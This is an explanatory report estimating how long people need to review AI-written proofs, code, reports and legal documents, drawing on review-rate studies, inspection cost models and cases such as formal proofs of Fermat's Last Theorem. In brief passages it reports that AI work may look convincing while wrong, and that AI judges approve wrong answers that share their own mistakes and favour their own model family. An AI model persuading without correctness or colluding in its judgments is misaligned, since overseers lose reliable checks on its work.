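Hales and colleagues thought their proof was most vulnerable where they had translated a statement by hand between two proof assistants. They had shown in Isabelle that a list of possible counterexamples was complete, then restated that result in HOL Light. An auditor has to compare the two versions, but this takes no mathematical insight. Most of the audit needs only training in the proof assistants, so a formal proof can save specialists' time even when the total hours don't fall.

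The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is even easier to review. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) quotes the version in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. The statement is that if *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers greater than 0, then *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* is not equal to *c*^*n*. A reviewer might ask why *a*, *b* and *c* have to be greater than 0 (otherwise 0^*n* + *b*^*n* = *b*^*n* would be a counterexample), but there is little else to check.

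This short review covers only the final theorem. Asher used AI agents to compare parts of the Lean proof with the papers it was based on, and found that some intermediate results covered only the special case the proof needed. None of the differences was a mathematical mistake, but anyone who wants to use an intermediate result elsewhere would have to read its formal statement as well.

### Formal proofs written by AI

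AI agents at Anthropic wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, they took 11 days and produced about 13 million lines of code, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that the same job could now be done in 30 hours. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been working on a formal proof of the theorem by a more modern route. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he congratulated Anthropic and noted that its proof followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument.

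At 200 lines per hour, reading 13 million lines of Lean code would take 65,000 hours. Nobody needs to read them all, because Lean checks them and people can concentrate on the few lines that state the theorem.

As formal proofs become easier to produce, they are also settling doubts about older proofs. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the corrected argument ran to more than 500 pages. It was formally verified in November 2026. That month the company Axiom Math also formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no person had fully understood. Axiom says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process, all correctable.

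Not every AI translation has been this good. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine describes the result as riddled with errors. Reviewers therefore can't assume that a Lean file matches the original text just because an AI company says it does.

### Two counterexamples found by AI

An explicit counterexample is the easiest evidence to check. The Jacobian conjecture was about maps defined by polynomials, such as one that turns three coordinates into three new ones. It said that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map reverses the first. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample that came from work by the AI model Claude Fable.

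To verify the counterexample, a reader calculates nine derivatives, combines them into the determinant and checks that everything but a constant cancels. The reader must also show that the map has no inverse, for example by finding two points that it sends to the same place. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes short code for verifying the map. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a formal verification dated the day of the announcement and mentions Lean verifications that appeared the same day. The mathematician Terence Tao called the counterexample extremely quick to verify in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

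The disproof of the unit distance conjecture two months earlier took more work, although it was also a counterexample. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. An OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number grows at least as fast as *n*^(1+ε), for some fixed ε > 0.

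Checkers had to follow a proof, because nobody can draw one of these arrangements and count the pairs. In one explicit version, ε is about 6 × 10^−38, and the arrangements come from high-dimensional number systems that are known to exist from theorems in algebraic number theory. Nine mathematicians outside OpenAI published a simplified version of the proof and their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

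Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, wrote that "it did not take long" to be convinced by the proof. Victor Wang thought the checking went fairly smoothly because the whole argument fits into a few pages, and he suspected that people would have been less willing to check the details of a longer one.

The paper has nine authors, but they may not all have checked the whole disproof. Timothy Gowers, for instance, said he lacked the background to assess it in detail. The group also spent some of its time simplifying the argument, which should make it quicker for later readers to check.

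Alon and colleagues don't say how long they spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution. But one of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, believed that the same experts could have found a counterexample themselves in about the same time if they had known to look for one. So the group must have spent a fair amount of time on the solution, even if Litt's own check was quick.

Wood also pointed out that a celebrated success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She expected that in many cases it would be easier for AI to convince people that it had a proof than to produce a correct one. Anyone who has to check everything a system produces therefore has to spend time on false proofs as well as correct ones.

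### Hundreds of results at once

By August 2026, OpenAI was publishing formal proofs alongside its papers. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company helped formalise the proofs in Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader checking the translation into Lean needs to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. The files listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

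After Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, Buzzard predicted that AI would eventually formalise new research as it appeared, according to Quanta Magazine.

That was not yet true of a much larger release on October 6, which contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, chosen from about 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. A referee typically spends about three times as long on a paper.

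Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. It also says that OpenAI had formalised 300 main results from the remaining 719 papers (about 42%). If each formalised result belongs to a different paper, 419 papers had no formal proof of their main result. Refereeing those at eight to ten hours each would take roughly 3,400 to 4,200 person-hours, and would produce only a referee's usual opinion of each paper.

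Some of the papers also depend on each other. The 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. A referee who approves the proof still won't know whether the theorem is true until someone has checked those two results.

The formalised papers also needed some human review. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Several mathematicians told The Verge that the Lean code did not consistently match the papers.

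According to Signal Desk, Buzzard saw three options for mathematicians: read work that might be wrong, wait for other people to read it, or wait for a formal proof. All three have drawbacks, and waiting for other people works only if somebody starts reading. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton expected to need months to check and digest the proofs of at least thirteen problems he cared about. He had only glanced at the papers but thought the quality of the writing varied wildly.

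Wilton also complained that OpenAI doesn't submit its results to journals. Journals have editors whose job is to find a referee for each paper. Without them, mathematicians choose what to read, and they will probably choose the famous problems. Nine people looked at the unit distance disproof, while an ordinary paper often has one referee and an obscure result from the October release may have no readers. So the quick verdicts in May and July are a poor guide to how long an ordinary AI-written proof will wait to be checked.

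OpenAI promised to pay for workshops on the results, which could help people understand them as well as check them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in the 372 solutions, if and when they understand them. People still have to work to understand a result that has a formal proof, so a planner who needs them to understand it should budget for that work separately.

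### Why the form of the evidence matters

The length of a proof says surprisingly little about how long people need to check it.

| Result | Evidence | Length | Checking by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Bailey, Greiffenhagen) | Prose proof | 129 pages as published | Two referees for a summer |
| Kepler conjecture, 1998 proof (Hales and colleagues) | Prose and computer calculations | not given | Years, without full certification |
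| Unit distance conjecture (Alon and colleagues) | Prose proof that a counterexample exists | A few pages | Nine mathematicians, hours not given |
| Jacobian conjecture (Ramos and colleagues) | Explicit counterexample | One formula for a map | Verified the same day |
| OpenAI's August results (noze) | Formal proofs | 249 pages of papers | Twelve formal statements to read |
| Zeros of the zeta function, October release (Leech and colleagues) | Formal proof | 199-page paper | Nine-line formal statement to read |

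The unit distance proof is far shorter than the paper on the zeta function, a function that describes how the prime numbers are spaced. But someone who only wants to know whether the results are true may need longer to check the unit distance proof, because they have to follow its reasoning. For the zeta function paper, they can read nine lines and let Lean check the rest.

Those nine lines are short partly because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already had a widely used definition of the zeta function. A theorem about newly invented objects might need pages of new definitions, and a reviewer would have to read all of them. Estimates of the time needed to review a formal proof should therefore be based on the number of lines in the statement and in any new definitions it depends on, not on the length of the proof.

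## Whether rates from human work hold for machine-generated work

Nearly all the rates so far come from people checking other people's work. Applying them to AI output assumes that AI-written work is about as hard to check as human-written work of the same size. If each line took 50% longer to check, the 50-hour estimate for the 10,000-line program would become 75 hours. Reviewers might also read AI-written work at the usual pace but miss more of its errors, which would lower the yield.

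### No author to rely on

Reviewers, including mathematics referees, save time when they know and trust the author. The person who submits an AI-written change may not understand it well enough to answer questions about it.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asking matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. For human-written changes, 78% said the author's track record affects how much they trust the code. For AI-written changes, 58% said the same of the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and 32% of the AI tool's reputation. When the logic is difficult, 53% sometimes trust a human author's reasoning, while 15% trust AI output because its tests pass.

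Reviewers who can't rely on the author have to check more themselves, so their reviews will probably take longer. The difference should be smaller when a competent person has already checked the AI's work and takes responsibility for it. Some respondents said they review such changes much like any others.

### Errors that look right

Of the 158 respondents who said AI-written changes are harder to approve, 64 complained that the AI lacked knowledge of the project, and 46 mentioned code that looks right but has a hidden mistake.

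*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, describes faults in programs that seemed to work when people tried them. The faults included outdated software packages and a fix that silently turned off checks on users' input. Only participants who had set aside time to read the code caught them.

Passing automated tests is also weak evidence that AI-written code is good enough. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed such tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI.

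The maintainers approved 68% of the human-written patches, although all of them had been accepted before. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejections were for poor style rather than faults. The AI models were from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones probably do better.

None of this shows that AI errors are harder to spot than human ones. Human errors can look right too, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored changes didn't lead to a disproportionate number of bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The eye-tracking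 experiment described earlier found, though, that people looked longer at code labelled as AI-written, unless it was very simple.

### More lines for the same job

A rate in lines per hour applies well to AI-written code only if each line does about as much as a line of human-written code. Many reviewers think it does less. About 27% of those who found AI-written changes harder to approve complained of needless complexity or duplication, and a similar share complained of the size of the changes.

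*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java written by people and three AI models. The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive, but it had more unused parts and leftover debugging code. It also had more high-risk security vulnerabilities, while the human-written code had more problems that make code hard to maintain. These were older models, so the pattern may have changed.

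Longer code doesn't necessarily take longer to review if it is also simpler. Suppose a person writes a feature in 200 lines and an AI system writes it in 300 simpler, repetitive lines. A reviewer who reads the human version at 200 lines per hour and the AI version at 300 needs an hour for either. A planner who assumes 200 lines per hour for both would allow an hour and a half for the AI version. Security flaws are still a reason to keep the slower rate, since one unsafe line may be hidden among hundreds of routine ones.

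### Reasons it may take less time

AI-written prose usually has few spelling or grammar errors, so copyeditors may be able to work near the fast end of their range. This is only a reasonable guess, because there don't seem to be any published counts of such errors. Copyeditors would still have to read every sentence to find the few errors.

Polished writing has a disadvantage for anyone checking its content, because it may lack the careless passages that prompt some mathematics referees to read more closely.

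AI systems can also supply tests and explanations with their code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 65% of respondents said they run or inspect tests for difficult logic when AI wrote the change, compared with 52% when a human wrote it. But only 24% said that tests of the risky behaviour usually convince them to approve an AI-written change, compared with 41% for a human-written one. The most common answer for AI-written changes, at 55%, was being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. Tests therefore seem to help reviewers read the code, but not to replace much of that reading.

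Extra material also takes time to check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a tool that wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments, to save the code's authors work. Reviewers who saw these patches spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. The increase disappeared when the tool kept the patches collapsed unless a reviewer opened them.

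An explanation can save time by leading the reviewer to check less carefully, and a log would record this as a fast review. One participant in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* skipped a careful review after reading a confidently worded summary.

### Where reviewers say their time goes

Rahman and colleagues also asked respondents to rank eight review activities by the time they spend on them. In the table, 1 means the most time and 8 the least.

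| Activity | Average rank, human-written | Average rank, AI-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning about difficult logic | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Checking tests for risky behaviour | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Inspecting the surrounding context | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Understanding the purpose from the description | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Running the code | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Weighing design and maintainability | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Coordinating with others | 6.1 | 5.7 |
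| Writing feedback | 5.3 | 6.1 |

Running the code rose the most in rank, and understanding the description fell almost as much. For AI-written changes, reviewers seem to spend relatively less time on the author's description and more on finding out what the change does. But the ranks don't show whether total time went up, because they would stay the same if every activity took twice as long.

A second paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), reports other answers from the same 239 people, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Seventy-eight percent of respondents said they have had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. About 61% said low-effort AI submissions from newcomers are a problem, though only 26% called it a major one and the rest called it minor.

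Respondents also said how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated tests. For a change meant to tidy the code without altering what it does, 52% were likely to accept a human-written version and 20% an AI-written one. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8% and 5%, so reviewers want an explanation there whoever wrote it. The differences may be exaggerated, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation.

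Many reviewers postpone or skip AI-written changes with vague descriptions (65%) or very large changes that aren't divided into parts (51%). A budget that uses a rate based only on completed reviews leaves out the time reviewers spend opening a submission, deciding it isn't ready and sending it back.

### Predicting which changes will take the most effort

In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the pull requests that would take the most effort to review before anyone reviewed them. They analysed 33,707 pull requests by AI agents in 2,807 code repositories, and trained a model on details available at submission, such as the number of lines and the types of file. They measured effort as the total number of reviews and comments, including automated ones, and classed the top 20% as high-effort.

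When tested on later pull requests, the model ranked a pull request that needed heavy review above one that didn't about 96% of the time. This fell to 83% in repositories it hadn't been trained on. If maintainers had flagged the 20% of pull requests with the highest predictions, they would have caught 69% of those that needed heavy review.

This measure of effort is a poor substitute for hours, because ten quick remarks count for more than one long reading that ends in approval. About 28% of the pull requests were merged within a minute of submission, and the median change among these was 68 lines. Reading that much in a minute would mean a rate of more than 4,000 lines per hour, so most of these changes were either read before submission or not read at all.

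In the study, size alone ranked pull requests correctly 93% of the time when tested on later ones, but only 65% of the time in new repositories, where guessing would give 50%. A team's own records are therefore likely to be much better for planning than a general rule based on length.

### When errors become rare

As AI systems improve, reviewers will have to read more correct work for each error. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images for something rare, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

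*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that there was nothing there. Their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably get worse. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners were not significantly less affected than novices. The average effect may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects.

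The effect also appears when people judge single images instead of searching for an object. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate slightly, because a majority vote amplifies whichever answer most people give.

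Code reviewers don't usually vote, and one who notices a defect is enough to get it fixed. But a second reviewer adds less if both expect the code to be correct and stop looking early, because they tend to miss the same defects. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from having two people search the same images.

These experiments all used images, and none seem to have been replicated with people reading code or prose. The closest test is the simulation in *Counting the Bandages*, where AI models reviewed drafts. When told the drafter's true error rate, the models checked more as the rate rose, but they tended to check either everything or nothing.

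The effect may be weaker in code review. People in the experiments could dismiss an image in seconds, whereas an inspection team has to follow every branch of a program whether or not it expects a defect. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger effect when people learned after each image whether they had been right, and code reviewers rarely get such feedback. Without it, the effect reversed in some experiments, and people began to count borderline cases as targets. A reviewer who rarely finds a real defect might similarly start objecting to trivial details, which would add false alarms.

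Even so, the yields from earlier experiments may be too high for clean AI-written work, because the code and papers in those experiments were full of errors. Readers may have less reason to keep looking for errors after reading twenty clean modules than after finding three errors.

Planting errors can help reviewers find real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays containing a T and pointed out each planted T afterwards. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Airports already do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to luggage scans.

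A software team could plant bugs in AI-written code, which would also let it measure the share of bugs its reviewers find. The planted bugs would have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, so the team would first need to know what those are. The method also has drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets raised false alarms in an earlier study, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better than having two people screen each image.

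### What better models mean for checking

Yield can fall as AI output improves even if reviewers behave perfectly rationally. *Counting the Bandages* has a simple model of this, in which a draft contains an important error with probability *q*. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average. Repairing it costs *R* minutes, and missing it costs *c* minutes later. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total should check for

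κ × ln(*q* ÷ *q*₀) minutes, where *q*₀ = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

and should not check at all when *q* is below *q*₀.

Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600. Then *q*₀ is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each and will find 92% of the errors. If 1% contain one, the reviewer should spend less than a minute on each and will find only 15%. In both cases, 0.85% of all drafts go out with an error, so the AI system that makes fewer errors saves checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

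Each tenfold drop in the error rate saves the same 11.5 minutes until checking stops being worthwhile. When a missed error does ten times as much harm, the reviewer should still spend about 12 minutes per draft at an error rate of 1%. Establishing that an AI system is good enough to use without checking also takes a lot of checking. In the first example, a team would need 352 drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.85%. The model assumes at most one important error per draft, so it suits a one-page brief better than a long program.

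The total number of missed errors can still fall when errors become rarer. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, someone who checks 1,000 items misses 35 errors when half of the items are bad, but only 3 when 1% are. The volume of work would have to grow about twelvefold to cancel that improvement. The number of changes merged each day into Anthropic's main code repository grew by about that much between May and September 2026.

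Checking also limits how much time AI can save. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on professional tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Experts who compared the finished work without knowing who had produced it took more than an hour per comparison and agreed with each other only 71% of the time. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that if an expert reviews every output, GPT-5 can speed up this work by at most 3.6 times, even if it never makes a mistake, because reviewing takes more than a quarter as long as doing the work from scratch.

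### Which rates transfer best

Rates for legal document review probably transfer best, at least when the AI system has only sorted the documents. A lawyer who checks its decisions still reads the same e-mails, so 20 to 30 unfamiliar documents per hour remains a sensible estimate. Copyediting rates should also hold for surface errors in AI-written reports, and may even be somewhat low.

Formal inspection rates are the best available for estimating how fast people can review AI-written code. The team goes through every line no matter who wrote it, so the pace depends less on trust in the author. However, the program's designer and coder normally take part, and someone else would have to fill those roles. The Personal Software Process limit of 200 lines per hour is less suitable because it comes from programmers who already understood the code they were checking. Google's figure of 39 minutes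 per change is even less suitable because it reflects small changes by colleagues.

Of the rates from human work, the eight to ten hours that referees spend on a mathematics paper applies least well to machine-generated work. Referees finish in that time because they trust the author and skip steps, which isn't safe when no competent person has checked the proof.

Yields are less reliable than rates for every kind of AI-written work, because they depend on how common the errors are and what they look like. No study yet appears to measure both active hours and yield on large machine-written artifacts. METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review took, but the human-written patches in its sample changed only about 17 lines on average, and nobody knows how many defects the maintainers missed.

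## Turning review rates into expert hours

People usually find more errors when they read more slowly, so a planner has to decide how much extra reading time is worthwhile. McCann (2004), in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, worked this out for code inspections at the defence company Lockheed Martin. McCann added the hours a team spends on inspection to the hours it later loses to missed defects, and found the inspection speed that minimises the total.

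### How slowly to read code

In the model, yield falls in a straight line as people prepare faster:

yield = 1 − 0.00075 × *R*

where *R* is the number of lines covered per hour of preparation. Going 100 lines per hour faster lowers the yield by 7.5 percentage points.

Preparation takes 1 ÷ *R* hours per line. In McCann's example, reviewers spend three person-hours in meetings for each hour of preparation. The whole inspection therefore takes *D* ÷ *R* hours per line, where *D* = 4.

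The example code has *I* = 0.04 defects per line, or 40 per thousand lines. A defect takes 4 hours to fix if the inspection finds it, but 20 hours to find and fix if it reaches testing. Each missed defect therefore costs *T* = 16 extra hours. The total cost per line, apart from costs that are the same at any speed, is

*D* ÷ *R* + *T* × *I* × 0.00075 × *R*

Faster preparation makes inspection cheaper but lets more defects through. The total is lowest when inspection and missed defects cost the same, which happens at

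*R*\* = √(*D* ÷ (*T* × *I* × 0.00075))

With McCann's numbers, *R*\* is about 91 lines per hour. At that rate, the inspection finds 93% of the defects and takes about 44 person-hours per thousand lines. This table gives the hours per thousand lines at four speeds.

| Lines per hour of preparation | Yield | Inspection | Missed defects, 16 hours each | Total | Total if a missed defect costs 160 hours |
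| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 98% | 138 | 14 | 152 | 277 |
| 91 | 93% | 44 | 44 | 88 | 481 |
| 200 | 85% | 20 | 96 | 116 | 980 |
| 300 | 78% | 13 | 144 | 157 | 1,453 |

The planner only needs to get the speed roughly right. At any speed from 60 to 140 lines per hour, the total is within 10% of the minimum. At 300 lines per hour, it is nearly 80% above the minimum.

If a missed defect takes ten times as much work to fix, the inspection speed that minimizes total work drops to about 29 lines per hour. Inspection then takes a little over three times as long, because the optimal inspection time grows with the square root of the work a missed defect causes. A tenfold difference is plausible for defects that reach customers. In one model that Briand and colleagues describe, a defect takes 2.5 hours of work during inspection, 25 during testing and 250 after release.

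When code has fewer defects, it makes sense to read it faster. At 7.5 defects per thousand lines, as in the 10,000-line program from the first section, the optimal speed is about 211 lines per hour, and inspection takes 19 person-hours per thousand lines.

These numbers are only illustrative. McCann replaced the project's confidential data with simulated data that had the same characteristics, so outsiders can't check the fit.

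McCann calculates the 91 lines per hour by dividing the lines by everyone's combined preparation time, so it is also not one person's reading speed. At that rate, a thousand lines take 11 hours of preparation. If four people share those hours equally and each reads all the code, each reads about 365 lines per hour. This may partly explain the model's high yields. At 200 lines per hour it predicts 85%, whereas Kemerer and Paulk found just over half for programmers reviewing alone, without a meeting.

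The straight line is least reliable at very low speeds, where it implies that a slow enough reviewer finds everything. McCann recommends fitting a curve instead near either end of the range. *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) analysed 340 reviews of specifications, designs and code at a Lucent centre in Nuremberg. Reviewers who prepared for longer found more defects, but the gains shrank as preparation time increased. A reviewer who slowed down to 29 lines per hour would therefore probably find fewer extra defects than McCann's formula predicts.

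Nuremberg's teams worked much faster than the model recommends. Their median code review covered 1,450 lines and took 8 person-hours, or very roughly 5.5 person-hours per thousand lines. They may have been reading too fast, or their code may have had fewer defects than McCann's example. They found an average of 7 defects per thousand lines, but nobody knows how many they missed.

Paulk estimates that yield rises by 2 to 4 percentage points for each extra hour of review per thousand lines, which provides a separate check. Suppose the code has 10 defects per thousand lines and each missed defect takes 16 hours to fix. An extra hour of review per thousand lines then saves 3 to 6 hours, if the slower reading is what raises the yield. With only 1 defect per thousand lines, the extra hour saves less than 40 minutes, so it isn't worthwhile.

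### Four worked estimates

The table applies the rates from earlier sections to four artifacts.

| Artifact | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000-line program | 20 hours, one person at 500 lines per hour | About 590 person-hours, IBM's team inspection |
| 100,000-word technical report | 50 hours, copyediting at 2,000 words per hour | 80 hours, copyediting at 1,250 words per hour |
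| 10,000 legal documents | 200 hours, at 50 per hour | 500 hours, at 20 per hour |
| One mathematics paper | 8 hours, a typical review | 50 hours, a long review |

Estimates of the time needed to review the program differ by a factor of 30. The lowest is about 20 hours, for one person reading at the upper limit from AgileConnection. Each member of IBM's four-person team spends about 147 hours on the code, seven times as long as that reader, which brings the team's total to about 590 hours. At 200 lines per hour, one person needs 50 hours.

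An article in Communications of the ACM gives 100 lines per hour as typical for a successful inspection. At that rate, the program would take 100 person-hours if the figure is for one person, or 400 if it is for a team of four.

Fifty hours is reasonable for a reader who already knows the system. For an AI-written program that nobody on the team understands, one reader should probably have about 147 hours, the same as each member of IBM's team. McCann also allows two hours per inspection for organising the work, so dividing the program into 50 inspections of 200 lines would add 100 hours.

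The range for the report is narrow because both figures are for copyediting. Checking the report's facts at Discover Magazine's pace of 125 words per hour would take 800 hours. Copyediting could also take longer than 80 hours. At the textbook rates for difficult prose, it would take 100 to 200.

The usual budget is 50 documents per hour, and researchers measured a pace near 20 per hour for unfamiliar material. The set could take more than 500 hours if many documents are long, so it makes sense to time a reviewer on a hundred of them before agreeing a price.

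Eight hours is enough for an expert to form an opinion on whether the proof in the mathematics paper is plausible, but checking every step may take more than 50. If there is a formal proof, the expert can skip most of the reading, and the estimate should depend on the length of the formal statement and any new definitions.

### When to pay for another reader

If each reader finds a share *p* of the errors, independently of the others, then *k* readers together find

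1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

When each reader finds half the defects, two readers find 75%, and it takes five to find at least 95%. The next table applies this to the 10,000-line program, assuming it has 75 defects and each reader spends 50 hours on it.

| Readers | Total hours | Share found | New defects from the last reader | Hours per new defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50% | 37.5 | 1.3 |
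| 2 | 100 | 75% | 18.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 150 | 88% | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 200 | 94% | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 250 | 97% | 2.3 | 21.3 |

If a missed defect wastes 16 hours, a fourth reader is worth adding, but a fifth isn't. If it wastes 160 hours, it is worth using seven readers.

*The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) studied the same trade-off with real reviewers. Sixteen professional developers, working alone, each read an 18-page software design with 19 known defects. The researchers then combined the individual results for every possible team of 2 to 15 people and calculated which team size saved the most effort.

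The best team size depended on how much effort it would take to find and fix a defect later, compared with the average effort one reader needed to find it. With no meeting, and not counting the effort to fix the defects found, the best team had five people when the later effort was three times as high and eight when it was five times as high. At ten times, the best team had 15 people, the largest size in the study. Adding a two-hour meeting made smaller teams better in many cases.

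These results suggest that two reviewers are too few when missed defects are expensive. But none of the 16 developers had taken part in an inspection before, and experienced reviewers might need less help from colleagues. Porter and colleagues found at Lucent that teams of two did as well as teams of four.

### Why extra readers find less than expected

The formula overestimates how many errors a group of readers will find when some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose half of the errors in a program are obvious, with a 90% chance that any one reader notices them, and half are subtle, with a 10% chance. Each reader finds half of the errors on average. But five readers find nearly all of the obvious errors and only 41% of the subtle ones, for a total of about 70% instead of the formula's 97%. Finding 95% of all the errors would take 22 readers.

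*An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (Schneider, Tsai and Martin, 1992) shows a similar shortfall. Nine teams checked the same document, which contained planted faults. Boodoo and colleagues report that each team of three graduate students found 35% of the faults on average, and that all nine teams together found 78%. Nine independent teams would have found 98%, and three or four would have been enough to find 78%, so more than half of the teams' effort went on finding the same faults again.

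Differences in difficulty can also mislead people who try to estimate how many errors remain. If two readers each find 50 errors and 25 are the same, the usual estimate of the total is 50 × 50 ÷ 25 = 100. But suppose a program has 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle as above. Two readers each find 50, but about 41 are the same, so the estimate is only 61. Together they have found about 59 different errors, so they would think they had nearly finished when about 41 were still left.

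Readers can also miss the same errors. If they all check a program against the same faulty specification, they will approve code that does the wrong thing. If a tenth of the errors are invisible to everyone on the team, the team will find at most 90%, however many readers it has.

Programmers also make related mistakes, even when they work separately. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines 27 versions of a program. People at two universities, working separately, had written them to the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

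AI reviewers are cheap to add, but they seem to share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, less than one such case would be expected. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

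Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes,

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

Part of the correlation may come from the test. The correct answer to each item was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been defensible answers.

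Even accurate models can tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies, each of which chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Ten weaker judges, made from five models with two prompts each, were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

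An AI reviewer may be especially bad at checking work by a similar model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes AI judges that marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake. The judges particularly overestimated the accuracy of models from their own company or family.

These models voted on answers, whereas code reviewers search for defects and don't need a majority, so the effective number of votes can't replace *k* in the formula for readers. But a planner shouldn't count five AI reviewers as five independent readers. A safer method is to plant errors and measure how many each added reviewer finds that the others missed. Giving people different tasks, as at Bosch, may reduce the overlap in what they find.

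### What a random sample can establish

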